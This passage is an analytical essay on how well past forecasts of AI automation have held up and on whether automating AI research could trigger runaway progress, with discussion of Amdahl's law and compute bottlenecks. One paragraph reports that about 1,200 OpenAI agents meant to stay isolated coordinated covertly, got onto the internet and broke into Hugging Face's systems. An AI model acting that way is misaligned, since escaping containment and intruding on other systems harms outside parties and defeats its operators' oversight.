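The second target has the same problem, with more at stake. OpenAI now expects an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and describes it as a system that works under human supervision. That resembles level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where AI does most of a task and a person approves the result. The earlier description, "fully automated," sounds like level 5. OpenAI could therefore announce success in 2028 while people who remember the earlier wording conclude that it failed.

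Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most quoted forecast about AI-written code at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He added that programmers would still need to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

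The first deadline was September 2025. Whether the forecast was right depends on whose code Amodei meant, which he did not say. For software in general it was badly wrong, since Claude Code wrote only about 4 per cent of the changes submitted to GitHub in early 2026 and no rival tool wrote nearly enough to make up the difference. Inside Anthropic it was about right, as Amodei said in October 2025 that the 90 per cent figure was already true of much of the company. But even a correct forecast about lines of code would have been weak evidence of how much of the engineers' work AI had taken over, and many people who repeated it seem to have taken it as a prediction about programmers' jobs.

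### Capability forecasts and job forecasts

People who compare old forecasts with events often conclude that forecasters expected AI's test performance to improve too slowly and job losses to come too quickly. The scored forecasts partly support this. Surveyed researchers' predictions were decades too late on mathematics and a few years too late on coding. Geoffrey Hinton was partly right about what deep learning would do in radiology but wrong about the need for radiologists. Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent figure was far too fast if read, as it popularly is, as a forecast of job losses.

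There are exceptions on both sides. Researchers' forecast for when machines would fold laundry was too early. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected far too small a fall in programmers' jobs, although most of the decline had causes other than AI. The AI researchers who underestimated machines at mathematics also gave very late dates for the automation of occupations, so their job forecasts were hardly too early.

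Who makes the forecast also matters. The forecasts of slow progress on tests came mostly from large surveys of researchers, many of them academics, and the most important were made before language models took off. AI 2027 and Amodei's statement came in 2025 from people at or near the leading companies, and both predicted somewhat faster change than has happened. Both also depended on AI changing how engineers work, which takes more than high test scores.

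The scored items therefore better fit a slightly different rule. Forecasters have tended to predict dates that were too late when software could quickly check whether the machine had succeeded, and too early when success meant that an organisation would work differently. This rule rests on perhaps a dozen cases, several chosen because people remember them, so it's a rough guide at best.

Forecasts about AI research fall on both sides of it, as the main ones still open show.

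| Forecast | Date | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a machine-learning study (2023 survey) | 2035 | AI reproduces the results with no human help |
| Write a conference-quality paper (2023 survey) | 2042 | AI does the study and the writing with no human help |
| Automated Coder (Kokotajlo, spring 2026) | Mid-2028 | A company would give up its engineers before its AI |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | March 2028 | OpenAI judges that AI can do research under supervision |
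| AI researcher as an occupation (2016 survey) | 2096–2140 | Machines do the whole job better and more cheaply |

Replicating a study is much like taking a test, because someone can compare the new results with the published ones. Based on the record so far, the 2035 forecast is probably too late. The forecast for writing papers may also be too late, though peer reviewers are a slower and less reliable check than a computer.

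The Automated Coder forecast is mostly about capability rather than jobs, because it depends on whether a company would rather lose its human coders or its coding AI. It could come true without any layoffs. Companies are unlikely to run the experiment, so the forecasters will have to infer the answer from staff surveys and estimated speed-ups, which are the least reliable measurements available.

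The forecasts that matter most for an intelligence explosion concern research that continues without people choosing its direction or approving its steps. These resemble the job forecasts more than the test forecasts, since they can come true only if a company reorganises itself around the machine and trusts its judgement. None of the forecasts that have come due concerned anything like this. The people Field and colleagues interviewed made similar predictions about the period before AI can develop AI by itself, but different ones about what follows. Half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such systems for internal use, in which case outsiders would have to rely on the companies to learn whether the forecasts had come true.

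## Which lessons from other occupations carry over to AI research

People who forecast the automation of other jobs often misjudged which tasks machines would master. They also underestimated the work that would be left for people, expected employers to adopt machines quickly, and measured success by employment. Forecasts about AI research could go wrong in the same ways. But AI research differs from driving or radiology because AI researchers build the machines that could automate their own jobs, and a better machine can speed up work on the next one.

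### Which research tasks machines master first

In other fields, a task's difficulty for people has been a poor guide to how soon machines master it. The supply of recorded examples and the ease of checking results have been better guides, and this seems to hold in AI research too. For example, making a training program run faster is hard for people but easy to check. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Real training runs would speed up far less, because the test's starting code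 leaves a lot of room for improvement.

Deciding what to try next takes a researcher far less time, but machines are worse at it. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher took a wrong turn during an open-ended investigation. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 had the better idea 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64 per cent of the time. But on 127 other occasions, when the researcher's move was strong, the models had the better idea only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model that scored 64 per cent on the first and 20 per cent on the second would have the better idea 42 per cent of the time overall.

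| Part of the work | Recorded examples | Checking | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Very many | Tests give a quick answer | Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026 |
| Running experiments | Many, mostly inside companies | Quick when the goal is a number | Far ahead of people on the training-speed test |
| Choosing research directions | Few | Results can take months | Ahead of people mainly where they had chosen badly |
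| Judging unclear results | Few | Often no agreed answer | Models still choose poor measures of success |

A company can move some work up this table by finding a way to score it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Staff had defined the score as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and nobody can quickly check whether a score measures the right thing.

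Two of the rules for predicting automation disagree about when research judgement will be automated. Erdil expected the reasoning parts of AI research to be automated early, partly because the best researchers are so much better than typical ones. Researchers seem to differ most in how well they choose problems, so his rule should put that task among the first to be automated, while the checking rule puts it among the last. The checking rule looks better so far, but the rise from 51 to 64 per cent took only five months. Anthropic suggests that research taste may turn out to be like explaining jokes, which AI systems failed at for a time and then learned.

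### How the remaining tasks limit the speed-up

Tasks that machines cannot do limit the output of a researcher as they do that of a radiologist. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90 of those days' work go 20 times as fast. That work now takes 4.5 days, the other 10 days are unchanged, and the project takes 14.5 days, a speed-up of 6.9. In general, if *f* is the share of the work that AI takes over and *k* is how many times faster that share goes, the speed-up is

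$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

However large *k* becomes, *S* cannot pass 1/(1 − *f*), which is 10 when *f* is 0.9. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and human review had already become the new bottleneck. The company now has Claude review every proposed change as well. Staff tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures, so people still have to look for the rest.

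The formula assumes that every project needs the same tasks in the same proportions. If researchers can drop some of the slow work, the limit on the speed-up rises. In the example, dropping 5 of the 10 remaining days, perhaps by no longer writing reports for colleagues, raises the speed-up from 6.9 to 10.5. If AI instead creates 5 days of new human work, such as checking agents for cheating, the speed-up falls to 5.1.

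Researchers may also be able to do less of a slow task and more of a fast one. For example, they could run ten cheap experiments instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage by which people shift from one input towards another when their relative cost changes by 1 per cent. If researchers divide their time in the best way and σ is not 1, the formula becomes

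$$S = \left[(1-f) + f\,k^{-(1-\sigma)}\right]^{-1/(1-\sigma)}.$$

When σ is 0, this reduces to Amdahl's law. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses σ = 0.61 for research tasks, within a range of 0 to 0.83.

| Share of work automated | Speed-up if *k* = 20 and σ = 0 | Highest possible if σ = 0 | Speed-up if *k* = 20 and σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 | 3.0 |
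| 80% | 4.2 | 5 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 | 12.0 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 | 18.9 |

At 90 per cent automation, moderate substitution less than doubles the speed-up when *k* is 20, but it raises the highest possible speed-up from 10 to about 370. A precise estimate of σ therefore matters much more if AI is expected to do research tasks a million times as fast than if it is expected to do them 20 times as fast.

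Some steps also take a fixed amount of time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If a new generation takes six months to produce and training takes three of them, making everything else instantaneous would only double the pace. Chan and colleagues point out that companies can keep improving an existing model after its main training run, and that more efficient training shortens the run, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

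### Computing power for experiments

The tightest limit may be computing power. Researchers test ideas by training and running models, and replacing the researchers with AI does not add chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and the final training runs 10 per cent.

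A larger research workforce would still help if researchers could get more out of each experiment by designing it better or running it at a smaller scale. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers' labour can replace computing. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they compared wages relative to the price of computing with how much computing each company used per employee. If relative wages double, a company with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 will use about six times as much computing per employee, while one with a σ of 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much.

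Whitfill and Wu's basic model put the elasticity of substitution (σ) between researchers and computing power at 2.58, which means that companies can easily replace one with the other. They then accounted for the growing size of the leading models. Chips got cheaper, but experiments near the size of the latest model got bigger, so the price of each one rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

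The choice between the two models matters because, if σ is below 1, adding AI researchers without adding chips eventually stops helping. Progress could then run away only if each discovery made the next proportionally easier, in which case it could have run away with human researchers alone. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing at every company. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in 2024 suggests that it was several times larger than training computing. The error would do little harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The basic model's estimate also dropped from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe this result as similar to the others,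 but it is below the crucial value of 1.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues still called the evidence inconclusive. The model behind the 0.61 value does not settle the question either, because it covers how far AI can replace human thinking but not the limits on computing power for experiments.

Other people have guessed how much faster researchers would have to work for overall AI progress to double in speed. A July note from METR (2026) estimated about 3.5 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed about 5 times. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the gain it observed, or roughly 40 times if the observed gain was the fourfold one its staff reported.

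These guesses imply very different weights for human work. If making researchers *u* times as fast makes overall progress *u*<sup>*a*</sup> times as fast, then *a* is about 0.55 for METR, 0.43 for Redwood and 0.19 for Anthropic. If researchers worked ten times as fast, progress would be 3.6, 2.7 or 1.5 times as fast, respectively. These figures may be too high if labour is a poor substitute for computing, because *a* would then shrink as researchers got faster.

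### Adoption inside AI companies

Slow adoption protected telephone operators for decades, and rules on payment and liability still protect radiologists. Neither protection is strong in AI companies. AT&T had to install switching equipment in every city, but an AI company can give a new model to its researchers as soon as it works, often months before customers get it. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues described said that AI researchers also know their models' weaknesses and can choose tasks that suit the models. No law requires a licensed person to sign off an experiment, and a failed experiment wastes computing time but doesn't harm a patient. The gain from the best idea in research also outweighs the losses from bad ones, so an agent that often fails can still be useful if somebody can recognise its successes.

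The companies' behaviour fits this. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used to run models that write code had grown 100-fold in six months.

But AI companies have their own reasons to hold back. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on security tests in isolation, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains such models without a live internet connection and reviews each one before staff can use it.

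An 11-day pause is about 3 per cent of a year, which is trivial next to AT&T's half-century. But if research ran at ten times today's pace, a company that paused for 11 days would lose about as much progress as it now makes in three and a half months, and would be under more pressure to skip the pause.

Governments could also make AI research more like medicine. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, want policymakers to consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period and keeping some automated research on isolated networks. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. Local opposition affects the supply of computing more immediately, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects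 in the first three months of 2026.

Past experience of slow adoption is a poor guide to how AI companies will use AI internally, unless they or governments decide to slow down. It is a much better guide to adoption elsewhere. Narayanan notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that factories took 40 years to replace steam with electric power, and a better AI model would not by itself make rebuilding a factory any faster.

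### Why headcount is the wrong measure

The number of AI researchers would be an even worse measure of automation than the number of programmers was. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, while AI went from suggesting snippets of code to writing whole files. These companies want as much progress as they can pay for, so when AI makes a researcher more productive, hiring another becomes more attractive, as long as there is enough useful work that only people can do.

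Headcount could also stay high after AI can do the work without people, because regulation or slow reorganisation may keep them employed, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Toner and colleagues warn that if automation comes quickly, companies could sideline their researchers before hiring and firing change. They think the mix of staff might be more informative than headcount. If a company laid off junior research engineers while hiring more research scientists, that would suggest management expected AI to take over the engineering soon.

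A forecast should therefore name either a speed-up or the share of tasks that AI completes without help. "AI will replace most AI researchers by 2029" is a poor forecast because a company could automate most of its researchers' old work and still double its staff. A better one would be "By the end of 2028, agents at OpenAI will complete, with no human help, at least 80 per cent of a random sample of research tasks that take a skilled person a week, as graded by an outside evaluator." The evaluation would show whether that forecast was right, but not how much faster research was going, so a forecaster would need to predict the speed-up separately.

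In their paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff how far AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher. This is a better measure than the number of junior researchers employed, although it has the usual weakness of asking people to judge their own tools.

### The case for self-accelerating progress

People who expect rapid acceleration think AI research is unlike every earlier occupation because the AI it produces does the work of improving AI. They also expect it to be among the first kinds of work to be fully automated, because it happens on computers, many of its goals are measurable, and AI companies have both the data and a strong commercial motive to automate it. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, the chips of a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers,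 whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

Whether this workforce would keep growing depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues measure this with the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the percentage improvement in software efficiency from 1 per cent more research. After full automation, software that runs 10 per cent more efficiently lets a company run 10 per cent more AI researchers on the same chips. If *r* is 1.5, those extra researchers make the software 15 per cent more efficient, which adds 15 per cent more researchers, and the next round adds 22.5 per cent. If *r* is 0.7, the initial 10 per cent increase leads to further gains of 7 and then 4.9 per cent, which continue to shrink towards zero.

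Central estimates of *r* from historical data in three areas of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

Defenders of this view have an answer to each bottleneck. If a few tasks resist automation, faster progress on everything else shortens the time until AI can do them too. If data run out, agents can make their own by trying changes and measuring the results, which works unusually well for AI research. If large experiments are too expensive, researchers can learn to predict their results from small ones, as they already do for some properties of models. Anthropic adds that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling up, seeing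 what breaks and fixing it, which agents now do well. Even if people always had to choose the direction, each person would direct far more work than before.

### The case for bottlenecks

Erdil and his Epoch AI colleague Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs across the economy, not from automating research. They estimated that research and development contributed only about 20 per cent of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. Much of the rest came from more and better equipment and from firms copying one another's methods. Computers have already automated nearly all of the arithmetic in research and some of the coding, but science did not speed up dramatically.

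Erdil and Barnett think a runaway process based on software alone is possible but unlikely. Algorithms, data and computing power have improved together, and if they depend on one another, better algorithms cannot make up for a fixed stock of chips. AI research also requires long-term planning and judgement. Erdil and Barnett expect that by the time AI can do all of AI research, it will already be able to do many other office jobs and will have spread widely through the economy.

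This order of events makes Erdil and Barnett's view testable. So far AI companies have automated their own work faster than other employers have, which fits the opposing view. But Erdil and Barnett's claim is about full automation, which has not happened anywhere.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of leading models, but only about 1.5 a year at small scale. Many improvements may therefore help only when companies also train bigger models. The historical estimates of *r* come from a period when computing was growing very fast, so they may overstate what researchers could achieve with a fixed supply of computing.

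Gains from agents could also come in spurts. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can improve it by more than a factor of two. Agents might quickly exhaust many such improvements, so progress would appear to accelerate for a few months until only the harder ones remained.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. Narayanan suggests that a shortage of knowledge may hold AI back, in addition to the lack of quick feedback in fields such as law. In medicine, even a perfect reasoner would have only existing medical knowledge to reason from, so the limits on human experts would also apply to the machines that replace them.

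Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out from current data whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmark results, a model needs about 15 per cent more effective computing to gain one point, whether from more chips or more efficient software. Software efficiency and research effort seem to have grown at about the same rate in recent years. Each new point therefore has to raise research effort by at least about 15 per cent for the acceleration to sustain itself.

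Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. If staff now work four times as fast, their productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because staff tend to overstate their gains and because research effort includes computing as well as people. With METR's conversion, making researchers four times as productive speeds up progress about 2.2 times, or about 5 per cent per point.

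However, an average can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain over those 8 would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### Evidence that could divide the two sides

Participants in the July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held both views and often talked past each other. Toner and colleagues attributed this to four different ideas of how automation proceeds.

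| Picture | AI's share of the work | Pace of progress | People's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Keeps rising | 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as fast | Shrinks towards nothing |
| Fizzle | Keeps rising | Levels off early | Shrinks |
| Amdahl's law | Stops rising at the hard tasks | Manageable | Doing the hard tasks |
| Expanding pie | Rises on old tasks, but new ones appear | Possibly very fast | Central |

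AI's share of the work keeps rising whether progress explodes or fizzles, so that share doesn't indicate which is happening. The pace of progress is also ambiguous at first. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which could be the start of an explosion. But Amdahl's law gives the same speedup if AI has made half the work 20 times as fast, and in that case the pace could never rise much further without more automation.

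Toner and colleagues warned that new data may not settle the argument, because each side can interpret the same evidence to fit its own view. In 2025 models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools. As AI takes over more tasks, those who expect fast progress think the automated tasks will help automate the rest sooner. Those who expect slow progress reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so progress on them only brings the next obstacle closer. If no obstacle has appeared yet, nobody can tell whether there isn't one or AI just hasn't reached it.

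Participants also disagreed about whether an AI that could do all of AI research could do much else. If it learned new skills from few examples, the effects outside the company could be sudden. If it needed a lot of data from each new field, or had to finish each slow physical experiment before designing the next, governments might have time to respond.

The workshop still produced a list of indicators worth collecting. Toner and colleagues arranged benchmarks for AI research in four levels, from engineering at the bottom through conducting experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, so they suggested timing how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. Inside companies, they gave priority to the size of the tasks that staff delegate, the pace of improvement in training methods and researchers' own impressions. They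 also suggested recording whether people keep having to take on new kinds of work, which would support the expanding-pie picture.

The dispute over computing power may be the easiest to narrow. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly give some research teams more staff or AI labour and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both. If most managers said that extra researchers would add almost nothing without extra computing power, having large numbers of AI researchers would look much less important.
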